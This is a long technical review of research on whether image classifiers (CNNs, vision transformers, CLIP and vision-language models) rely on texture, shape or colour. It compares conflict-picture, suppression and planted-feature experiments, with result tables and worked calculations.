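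The result for 9×9 patches is better evidence for texture, because 81 pixels leave little room for an object part. But the patches also contain colour, and the 9×9-patch network that Singh and colleagues tested was about as sensitive to colour changes as ordinary CNNs. No one has measured how much of the 70% accuracy remains in greyscale.

BagNet's accuracy doesn't show that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge tested several of them. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that roughly preserves local patterns. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The method doesn't work well with ResNet features, so this result may not apply to ResNets.

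In another test, they covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all at once. If a network simply adds up local evidence, as BagNet does, the evidence lost by covering all the patches should equal the sum of the evidence lost by covering each one. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the photograph affected one another more. VGG-16 is therefore fairly close to a collection of local detectors, while a ResNet also uses relations between distant parts.

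### Training on pictures with misleading textures

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to test whether a CNN can learn shape when texture doesn't help. They repainted every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The brushwork is unrelated to the class, so a network that relies on texture should fail.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias on the conflict pictures was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training pictures and the conflict pictures, so the retrained network can't simply have learned to ignore the quirks of one method.

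The table gives the top-5 accuracy in per cent when training and testing use the same kind of picture.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches are far less useful for classifying the repainted pictures, so style transfer removes much of the local evidence. A standard CNN can make up for most of this loss by combining information over larger distances. This makes it unlikely that the architecture prevents CNNs from learning shape.

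The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues take as a sign that shape features transfer well. But they started its training from weights already trained on ImageNet, so some of that score may come from what it retained from the earlier training. The repainting also changes both colours and textures, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary network was missing the original colours or the original textures.

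A shape bias of 81% may not mean that a network relies on *global* shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a larger, abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, and one trained on style-transferred pictures did so in only 14.3%. The second network's internal features still grouped the pictures by scene rather than by hidden shape. In the conflict pictures, too, networks may often make shape choices by responding to local shape. Kim and colleagues found that the classes whose shapes networks recognised in those pictures tended to be the ones they recognised from edge drawings, but they found no such tendency for silhouettes.

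### How the training recipe creates a texture bias

Hermann and colleagues tested directly whether CNNs find texture easier to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ambiguous pictures, once with the shape as the correct answer and once with the texture. One of their three data sets used Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a small one, such as an H built from small Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The comparison is fair because the two come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale.

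On the Navon figures, both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large ones. The networks could also learn the shapes in the conflict pictures. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from a general tendency of CNNs to learn texture first.

Random cropping is one cause of the bias towards texture, since the standard crops may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. When Hermann and colleagues used only the centre of each photograph, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

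They then returned to random crops and added changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. Accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

| Training recipe | Shape bias | Shape class chosen | Texture class chosen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
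| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + all distortions more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The larger crops added 12.6 points, the largest single gain. Any comparison with CIFAR-10 networks would therefore have to use the same cropping.

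Colour distortion added 6.3 points without reducing accuracy. Style transfer copies the colours of the texture picture as well as its surface pattern, so some answers counted as texture choices may be responses to colour. A network trained with distorted colours would give fewer such answers. Colour distortion could also have other effects, but repeating the original test with greyscale conflict pictures would show how much colour contributes.

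A network that classifies by texture may still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to their internal features to identify the shape or texture class of a conflict picture. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers got 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures right. Using ResNet-50's features just before it averages its final feature maps, they got 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures right. Classifiers fitted to later layers identified shape less accurately, so much of the preference for texture arises near the output, where the network turns its features into class scores.

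The table also shows that accuracy fell as shape bias rose. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found the same pattern in a comparison of ImageNet models. But when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures with the same training settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Kim and colleagues reproduced both patterns with the conflict pictures. The likely explanation is that better architectures extract more shape, while training that discourages texture makes a network discard information useful on ImageNet.

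### Transformers, captions and image generators

Newer models classify by texture less often. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and found a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in most standard CNNs. The most extreme case is a transformer pretrained on about four billion images, for which *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87%.

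Attention, the transformer's way of mixing information between positions, is probably not the reason by itself. Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods. The modified network had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) presents a CNN with kernels up to 31 positions wide, which had a much higher shape bias than Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. Shape bias seems to depend on how much of the picture a layer can combine at once.

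Training with language also affects shape bias. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions instead of fixed class labels. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that they had a higher shape bias than models trained on labels, with a maximum of 46.4%. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), the smaller of two CLIP transformers trained on the same data scored 63% and the larger scored 54%.

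The same study found that further training on ImageNet weakened CLIP's shape bias, and that the shift from shape to texture was greater when this training used larger images. This agrees with the texture half of the hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test colour. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, standard networks still mostly chose texture over shape on conflict pictures of only 64×64 pixels, made from Tiny ImageNet. Much of the fine surface detail is gone at that size, so the copied colours may account for more of the texture choices.

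Programs that generate pictures from text have the highest shape bias. They can be used as classifiers by checking which class description best fits a picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, close to the human average of 96%.

Changing the training pictures can produce a high shape bias without a huge model or a new architecture. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and became clearer during training, to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. With 1.5 million training photographs, its shape bias was 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A milder version of the method gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training (65.0% instead of 63.0%), so more shape bias doesn't always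 reduce accuracy.

They also tested the three changes separately. Gradually increasing the contrast gave a shape bias of 73%, while gradual sharpening gave only 41%. Blur removes fine texture much as shrinking a picture does, but its effect may have been limited because it was used for only part of the training and the test pictures were sharp. A network trained and tested only on small images might behave differently.

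### Choosing the feature by instruction

Vision-language models join an image network to a language model, so they can answer questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the conflict pictures to many of these models and asked them to pick the best description from the 16 classes. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so current models may score differently.

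Many of these vision-language models use a CLIP network to process the picture. Adding the language model changed the shape bias by −9.5 to +7.4 points compared with the image network alone. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, almost all the probability went to a single answer. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture classes were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. The image network seems to pass on information about both shape and texture, and the language model then selects one.

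Gavrikov and colleagues also changed the question, for example by asking the model to identify the primary shape or texture. They used another language model to search for more effective wordings. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often it named one of the two correct classes. Instructions to use texture usually had more effect than instructions to use shape, probably because the models already favoured shape.

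Instructions change people's answers in a similar way. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. As with InternVL-Chat, the pictures and their size stayed the same. A shape-bias score can therefore depend on the wording of the question as well as on what the viewer can recognise.

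## Suppressing shape, texture and colour one at a time

ImageNet networks mostly chose the texture class in the conflict pictures. Burgert and colleagues doubt that this shows how much the networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. They weakened one kind of feature at a time in real photographs and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. A standard CNN lost by far the most accuracy when they broke up local shape.

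### Objections to the conflict pictures

Their first objection is that style transfer copies more than texture. A boat painted in the texture of chairs also takes on the chairs' colours and pieces of their contours, so a network that labels it "chair" may be recognising a chair leg. Kim and colleagues found independent evidence that style transfer copies shape. How well networks recognised each class by its copied texture was correlated with how well they recognised it from pure shape pictures (silhouettes and edge drawings), and there should be no such correlation if the copied textures were pure.

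The copied texture also fills the background. ResNet-50 averages its final grids over all positions, so if the object covers a third of the picture, three times as many positions support the texture's class as the object's class. The networks' texture bias was weaker in Geirhos and colleagues' cut-out version, where the texture stopped at the object's outline, which supports this objection.

Finally, people in the original experiment answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. This affects only the comparison between people and classifiers, which was already doubtful because many of the copied textures are hard to recognise.

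### How the suppressions work

To suppress shape, Burgert and colleagues cut each photograph into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. In a 224×224 picture, a 3×3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these destroys the arrangement of the object's parts, but an ear or a wheel often stays whole inside one patch, so they call this global shape suppression. A 6×6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide and cuts through many of the parts as well. They call this local shape suppression, although it destroys global shape too.

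To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours of a similar colour count for more, so the filter smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. With their settings, the standard formula is:

weight = exp(−distance² / (2 × 75²)) × exp(−colour difference² / (2 × 170²))

The filter is only 12 pixels across, so the distance between pixels hardly affects the weight. Suppose the colour difference is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue. Two hairs in a dog's fur that differ by 60 get a weight of 0.94 and blend together. A white hull and a dark sea that differ by 500 get a weight of 0.01, so the outline of the hull stays sharp. But if the dog lies on a carpet of a similar brown and the difference is 120, the weight is 0.78, and the filter blurs the dog's outline almost as much as its fur.

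Colour suppression was plain greyscale conversion.

They checked the shape and texture suppressions on 800 ImageNet photographs. They estimated texture from how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture's energy lies in high frequencies. They estimated shape from how similar the edges are to those of the original and how well the changes in brightness from pixel to pixel correlate with the original ones. The table gives the average of each pair of measurements, where 1 means unchanged. It also includes two alternative methods, Gaussian blur and rotating each patch in place.

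| Suppression | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffling, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter was chosen because it preserves shape better than blur does. But by these measurements it leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to affect the conclusion.

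### What people and networks keep

The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog and airplane. Most were those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people saw each photograph in one version for a fifth of a second, then clicked on a category name in an alphabetical grid or on "not clear". A network counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%.

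The result is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on suppressed pictures / accuracy on original pictures

A ResNet-50 with standard training classified 95.4% of the original photographs correctly. Its relative accuracy after 6×6 shuffling was 27.6%, so it recognised 0.276 × 95.4% = 26.3% of the shuffled photographs. The table gives relative accuracy in per cent.

| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
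|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

People and all the models in the table lost the most accuracy when the patches were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The CLIP model's results were the closest to people's in every column.

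The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the gap between 28% and 62% must come from training. It is less clear what the network learned from the modern recipe, which includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. A network trained this way has seen many objects interrupted by straight edges and may simply be used to them. Burgert and colleagues mention this kind of overlap between training and test as a limitation. Modern training doesn't always help, since an EfficientNet kept only 24% without local shape and a MobileNetV3 22%.

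The standard ResNet-50 differs slightly from the network in the 2019 experiment. Its random training crops covered at least 30% of the photograph instead of the usual 8%. Larger crops favour shape, so it may have relied somewhat less on texture from the start.

The 50% threshold makes the losses look larger but doesn't change their order. When the highest-scoring category counted as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape, compared with 28% under the threshold, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, compared with 65%.

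Geirhos and colleagues claimed that textures matter more than *global* shapes. The standard ResNet-50 did slightly worse with texture suppressed (80%) than with global shape suppressed (83%), even though the filter left about half of the texture in place. The new result therefore contradicts the popular version of the claim, that CNNs use texture and not shape, much more than it contradicts the original.

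### Single classes and combined suppressions

Averages over 16 categories could hide differences between classes, so Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, a class kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture. Of all classes, 88.0% depended more on local shape than on texture, 94.2% more on local shape than on colour, and 77.6% more on texture than on colour.

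The loss without texture was almost twice as large here as with the 16 categories (38% against 20%). One likely reason is that confusing two dog breeds doesn't count as an error when the only category is "dog". The 800 photographs in the first test were also unusually easy. Classifiers seem to need texture more for narrow classes, just as they need colour more.

Most of the exceptions are unsurprising. Corn, guacamole, stone wall, zebra, spider's web and bookstall depended unusually little on local shape, and most of them are surfaces or repeating patterns. Texture mattered unusually much for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray, the American alligator and a rattlesnake. More surprisingly, the classes that relied strongly on colour include sunglasses, ladle, coffeepot, chain and gong, several of which are metal objects without one typical colour. Removing colour may make them look like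 other metal objects, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Greyscale conversion, too, reduces accuracy more with the full class list than with 16 categories. In *The Shape of Events*, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% on greyscale ImageNet photographs. It kept 84% of its accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 kept 92% with 16 categories.

Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two features at once, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on smaller collections of photographs. It did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and lost nearly all its accuracy when only colour remained. An ordinary network can evidently do little with colour alone, whereas the successful colour-only networks of Ge and colleagues had learned from pictures that kept only colour.

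### Medical and satellite images

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works, says in its article *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images* that the work began as an attempt to compare models of everyday photographs with models of satellite images. Conflict pictures don't work for this comparison, because a field or a residential area has no outline to combine with another texture, but researchers can still filter or shuffle satellite images.

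Data sets with few classes are easier to guess, so for this comparison Burgert and colleagues corrected for chance:

relative accuracy = (suppressed accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

On STL-10, which has ten classes and so a chance accuracy of 10%, their pretrained network was right 98% of the time. If suppressing one feature lowered this to 54%, the relative accuracy would be (54 − 10) / (98 − 10) = 50%.

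ResNet-50s trained in the same way on photographs, medical images and satellite images relied on different features. On photographs, suppressing shape reduced performance the most. On most of the medical sets, which include skin lesions, blood cells and tissue samples, converting the images to greyscale caused a large loss. (Chest X-rays are already grey.) Suppressing texture also caused a moderate loss on the tissue and blood cell sets. The satellite networks relied more on texture than the other two groups did, and also noticeably on colour.

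All of these pictures were at least 224 pixels wide. If large images were enough to make networks rely on texture, the medical networks should have relied mainly on texture too. The features that distinguish the classes seem to matter more than image size. Pathologists stain tissue to make its colour informative, and a ploughed field has little besides its texture to identify it.

ImageNet training itself also moves a network towards shape, at least compared with training on a small or specialised collection. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, suppressing texture or colour did up to 20% less damage and suppressing shape did up to 7% more. Similarly, the networks for everyday photographs were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour when they started from random weights, and the flower classifier kept a fairly high accuracy even after aggressive shuffling. This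 agrees with the heavy losses of flower classifiers in greyscale.

### False edges and leftover texture

Shuffling removes shape, but it also adds straight borders between patches that weren't neighbours in the original image. The texture scores can't reveal this added detail because Burgert and colleagues capped the scores at 1, so extra fine detail along the borders would still show up as "unchanged".

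As a control, they copied the two-pixel-wide borders from the shuffled picture onto the original. This adds the false lines but leaves every patch in its place. The table gives the relative accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Lines only, 4×4 | Shuffled, 4×4 | Lines only, 8×8 | Shuffled, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81 | 55 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 84 | 55 | 34 |
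| ConvNeXtV2 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 35 |

Shuffling always did more damage than the lines, so the lines alone can't explain the results, as Burgert and colleagues conclude. But the lines do account for a good deal of the damage. On the 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 points to the lines, half of the 93 it lost to shuffling, and the modern ResNet-50 lost two thirds as much to the lines as to shuffling. Only ConvNeXtV2 had a small share, at 9 points of 65. These shares are rough, because the lines also interrupt real outlines a little and the two effects needn't simply add up. Still, the 28% for the standard ResNet-50 on the 6×6 grid probably overstates how much it depends on local shape.

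The filter introduces an error in the other direction. It leaves about half of the texture, so the 80% probably understates how much the network depends on texture. Both errors bias the results towards the conclusion that shape matters more.

### Where texture ends and local shape begins

Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. A coat of spots is a texture under both this definition and Geirhos and colleagues', but the suppressions don't treat it as one.

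If a Dalmatian's black spots are 20 pixels wide, its coat survives "texture suppression", because black and white differ so strongly that the bilateral filter barely changes the spots. Shuffling does much more damage. A spot stays whole only if it lies entirely inside one 37-pixel patch, which has a probability of about (18/37)² = 24%, so shuffling cuts roughly three quarters of the spots. A network that recognised Dalmatians purely by their coat would therefore lose little accuracy from the filter and perhaps a lot from shuffling, and would be classified as relying on local shape.

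Neither test removes a zebra's stripes. The filter leaves them sharp, and they are still stripes when the image is cut into pieces. This may be why the zebra appears among the classes with low reliance on local shape but not among those with high reliance on texture.

Very fine texture mostly survives 6×6 shuffling, which leaves about 61% of positions undisturbed for a detector that covers 9×9 pixels, like the smallest BagNet. If a standard ResNet-50 relied mostly on texture that fine, it should have kept far more than 28%, unless the false edges caused extra errors. The suppression results therefore count against the idea that networks learn ImageNet classes mainly as fur-like surface detail. The network seems to need structures 10 to 40 pixels wide, but the results don't show whether these are object parts, such as eyes and wheel rims, or elements of a coarse texture. One could test this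 by shuffling whole spots or scales on a surface without cutting them, which would keep the texture intact and destroy only their arrangement.

*Position* argues that most evidence for shape bias comes from sensitivity to local fragments and contours and doesn't show that a network captures the structure of a whole object. This fits the data well, since the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the global arrangement was removed.

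In the slides for that paper, *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) adds that suppression removes neither cue completely, and reports a small experiment meant to avoid this problem. In the training pictures, which were 28×28 pixels with a neutral background, squares always contained stripes and circles always contained dots, so either shape or texture was enough to learn the task. When the textures were swapped to test preference, the networks classified by texture. In the test of sufficiency, they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

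The CNNs did better with texture than with shape even in pictures smaller than those of CIFAR-10, though the experiment compared only those two cues. The larger conclusion, that the bias comes from the architecture of CNNs, is harder to accept, because Kayyam also tested a fully connected network, which has no small sliding kernels, and it too did better with texture alone. Results from two artificial classes are also weak evidence of what a network learns from a thousand real ones.

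### Matching the damage

In the most direct reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues argue that the loss in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on the suppressed feature and on how much useful information the suppression destroys. If shuffling destroys more of that information than the filter does, a larger loss from shuffling doesn't show that the network relies more on the feature it suppresses.

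They therefore tried to measure the damage without using a neural network. They described each picture by a long list of numbers that record the strength of patterns at several scales and positions, and found the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. They then computed how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread within each category:

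separability = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − separability after suppression / separability before

If separability is 3.0 for the original images and 2.1 after blurring, the damage is 1 − 2.1/3.0 = 0.3. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture and shape at many strengths and compared the losses at equal damage. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, lost more from texture suppression than from shape suppression in this comparison, which reverses the 2025 conclusion.

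They also replaced the suppression methods, using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape. Grid distortion warps the image without cutting it, so it creates no false edges. The table shows relative accuracy in per cent at one fixed setting of each method, before any matching.

| Network | Blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 72 | 88 |
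| ConvNeXt | 64 | 75 | 90 |
| EfficientNet | 75 | 73 | 94 |
| Average of five CNNs | 68 | 72 | 91 |
| Average of five transformers | 84 | 84 | 96 |

Blur already did more damage than distortion to four of the five CNNs here, so much of the reversal may come from the new suppressions rather than the matching. Bending preserves local shape much better than cutting does, because a bent ear is still recognisably an ear. Blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter, since it weakens edges more.

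The damage scale also has problems. It is based on only 800 photographs, each described by up to 512 numbers, and the same photographs are used to set the scale and to measure separability before suppression. With so many numbers for so few pictures, some of the separation is bound to be accidental, and almost any change to the pictures will reduce it. The numbers also record where each pattern lies in the picture. Bending moves patterns, so its damage score may be too high for a network that tolerates small shifts. That would make the networks look more robust to shape suppression than they are at a given level of damage. Jiang and colleagues got broadly similar results with three other measures of separation, but changing the measure doesn't fix a weakness in the picture descriptions.

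The reply shows that the ranking of texture and local shape depends on how they are suppressed, but it is less convincing as proof that texture comes first. Repeating the comparison with bilateral filtering and patch shuffling on the same damage scale would show how much matching the damage alone changes the ranking. Colour came last for all ten networks in the reply and for every network in the 2025 experiment, so its low rank on ImageNet photographs is the more secure finding.

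### How both experiments can be right

A network can prefer texture and still lose much of its accuracy when shape is suppressed. Suppose a network adds up points for each class. For a photograph of a cat, the cat class gets 5 points from texture and 3 from local shape, while the highest-scoring wrong class gets 4 from accidental resemblances.

- In a conflict picture, elephant skin brings 5 points for "elephant" and the cat's shape 3 for "cat". The network answers "elephant".
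- The bilateral filter halves the texture points. The cat keeps 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 points, more than 4, and the network is still right.
- Shuffling removes 80% of the shape points, which leaves 5 + 0.6 = 5.6. But the false edges add 2 points to the wrong class, which now has 6, so the network makes a mistake.

This network follows texture when the features conflict, but it fails only when the experimenter suppresses shape. If the experimenter could remove each feature completely without disturbing the others, the network would fail without texture (3 points against 4) and succeed without shape (5 against 4). With cleaner tools, the experimenter might therefore find that this network relies on the feature it prefers. That need not be true of every network, since the ship-and-frog classifier preferred shape but needed colour.

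Some networks have now been given both kinds of test. *The Shape of Events* describes a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet photographs with guidance from a second network that had seen only recordings from an event camera. Event cameras register changes in brightness, so they pick up mostly edges. The guided network classified the conflict pictures by shape more often than an ordinary ResNet-34 did. It also relied more on shape, since its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffled patches got smaller.

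In a larger comparison, Kim and colleagues applied several tests to 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Some of the training methods taught the network to ignore misleading textures, so one would expect these networks to use shape more. The suppression test showed no such increase. Kim and colleagues take this as a fault in the test. It could also mean that a network can learn to ignore misleading textures without needing local shape any more than before to classify ordinary photographs.

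## Training sets with planted colour, texture and shape features

Photographs can't show whether networks inherently favour colour, texture or shape. A network may classify ImageNet photographs by texture because textures are easier for it to learn, or just because they fill more of the picture or go with a class more consistently. It is also hard to measure how much of each feature a photograph contains. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph sideways by five pixels, the measures of remaining shape that Burgert and colleagues had used fell substantially, although the object looked the same.

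Researchers can avoid these problems by planting the features themselves. They draw artificial pictures, or add a marking to real ones, and decide how large each feature is and how often it appears with each class. During training, two or more features indicate the same class. The researchers then test the network on pictures in which those features indicate different classes, to see which feature its predictions follow.

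### Ten features in every combination

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) drew ten features on a black background: circles in four colours, three shapes (square, triangle and plus sign) and three textures (banded, blocky and wavy). Each picture contained two features, so there were 45 possible pairs. They treated each pair as a class, divided the classes into nine sets of five so that every feature appeared once in each set, and trained a ResNet-18 on each set.

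Suppose one class combines a plus sign with a red circle, and another combines a blue circle with a wavy texture. A test picture of a plus sign and a blue circle then contains half of each class, and the network's answer shows which half it prefers. Wolff and Wolff tested every network on all 45 pairs and gave each feature a score:

preference = times the network chose the feature's class / test pictures that contain the feature

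The features came in three sizes, with at least one colour, one shape and one texture in each. The more pixels a feature covered, the more the networks preferred it. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed too. Enlarging the blue circle enough can therefore make a network choose it over the plus sign. After accounting for size, Wolff and Wolff found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

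They then kept the sizes fixed and made the blue circle a less dependable sign of its class. Preference for it fell steadily as its hue varied more from picture to picture, and as they left it out of more of its class's training pictures. Shifting its hue towards green reduced the preference for both the blue and the green circle. Wolff and Wolff summarise their results in a rule:

preference = signal (number of pixels) − noise (variation within a class, overlap between classes, unreliability)

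The rule has no units or weights, so it can't predict a score. The experiment used only one architecture and 1,500 training pictures per network. The features also weren't fully separated, since a coloured circle has an outline and a plus sign has to have some colour.

### Conflict pictures without the background

Wolff and Wolff also applied the idea to the conflict pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, in which the copied texture covers the background as well as the object. They replaced the background with white, then shrank the object, and tested the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 each time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shape bias and the share of pictures that the network assigned to either the shape class or the texture class.

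| Conflict pictures | Shape bias | Shape class chosen | Texture class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 88% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89% | 38% | 5% |

With a white background, the network mostly chose shape, but this correction also makes the outline stand out more. Geirhos and colleagues still found a texture bias when they pasted textures into silhouettes on white. Wolff and Wolff think the results differ because style transfer keeps the edges inside the object, while a silhouette loses them.

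Shrinking the object favoured shape even more, presumably because it removes more of the surface than of the outline. This is some evidence against the colour claim, because the colours copied along with the textures were still there after shrinking, yet the network chose the texture class in only 5% to 7% of the pictures. But this network had learned from large photographs, and one trained on small pictures might respond differently.

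### Which of two features a network represents

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 224×224 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Two of the three features were equally reliable, always indicating the same class. Hermann and Lampinen then fitted linear classifiers to the networks' internal representations to test how well these still distinguished, say, a triangle from a square.

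When colour and shape both predicted the class, the linear classifiers recovered colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape much less well. In some layers, they recovered shape less accurately than from an untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the class, they recovered shape more accurately than texture. Colour was also the easiest to recover from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, so the preference may come partly from what random kernels already separate.

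This order seems to conflict with Wolff and Wolff's finding. Pixel count partly explains the order, since colour covers the whole object while shape shows mainly at the outline. But texture covers as much of the object as colour and still came last, so pixel count can't be the only factor.

A network doesn't necessarily rely on a feature that is easy to recover from its internal activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activity. According to *Representation biases* (2025), researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

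Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance in a task whose inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones rather than images. A weighted sum of the entries was enough to extract the easy feature, while the hard one required comparing entries with one another. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy feature.

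### Colour and shape in the same object

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, by Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), reports the clearest preference for colour. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer on 64×64 pictures of a single object on a black background. The object's colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the models on pictures that mixed these features freely, and all three classified by colour almost every time. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other features was no better than guessing.

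Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the complexity of each feature. The smallest version of the ResNet they found that could learn a feature with less than 1% error on the training pictures had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. Many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

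Wolff and Wolff's rule also predicts that the classifier will learn colour. Colour again covers more pixels than the outline, and a red square is the same red in every picture, while its outline appears in many positions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the classifier learned colour because it is simpler or because its signal is stronger and less noisy. It also didn't include texture.

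### A single pixel against an object

The number of pixels a feature covers is, alone, a poor predictor of whether networks will rely on it, as experiments with real photographs and a tiny planted feature show. In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 224×224 pixels and changed one pixel in each, using the same position and colour throughout a class. Networks trained on these pictures were almost perfect on new pictures with the right pixel. When the researchers gave each class another class's pixel, accuracy fell to zero because the networks classified by the pixel. Without a planted pixel, accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Noise masks, such as a class-specific scatter of black and white dots, had the same effect.

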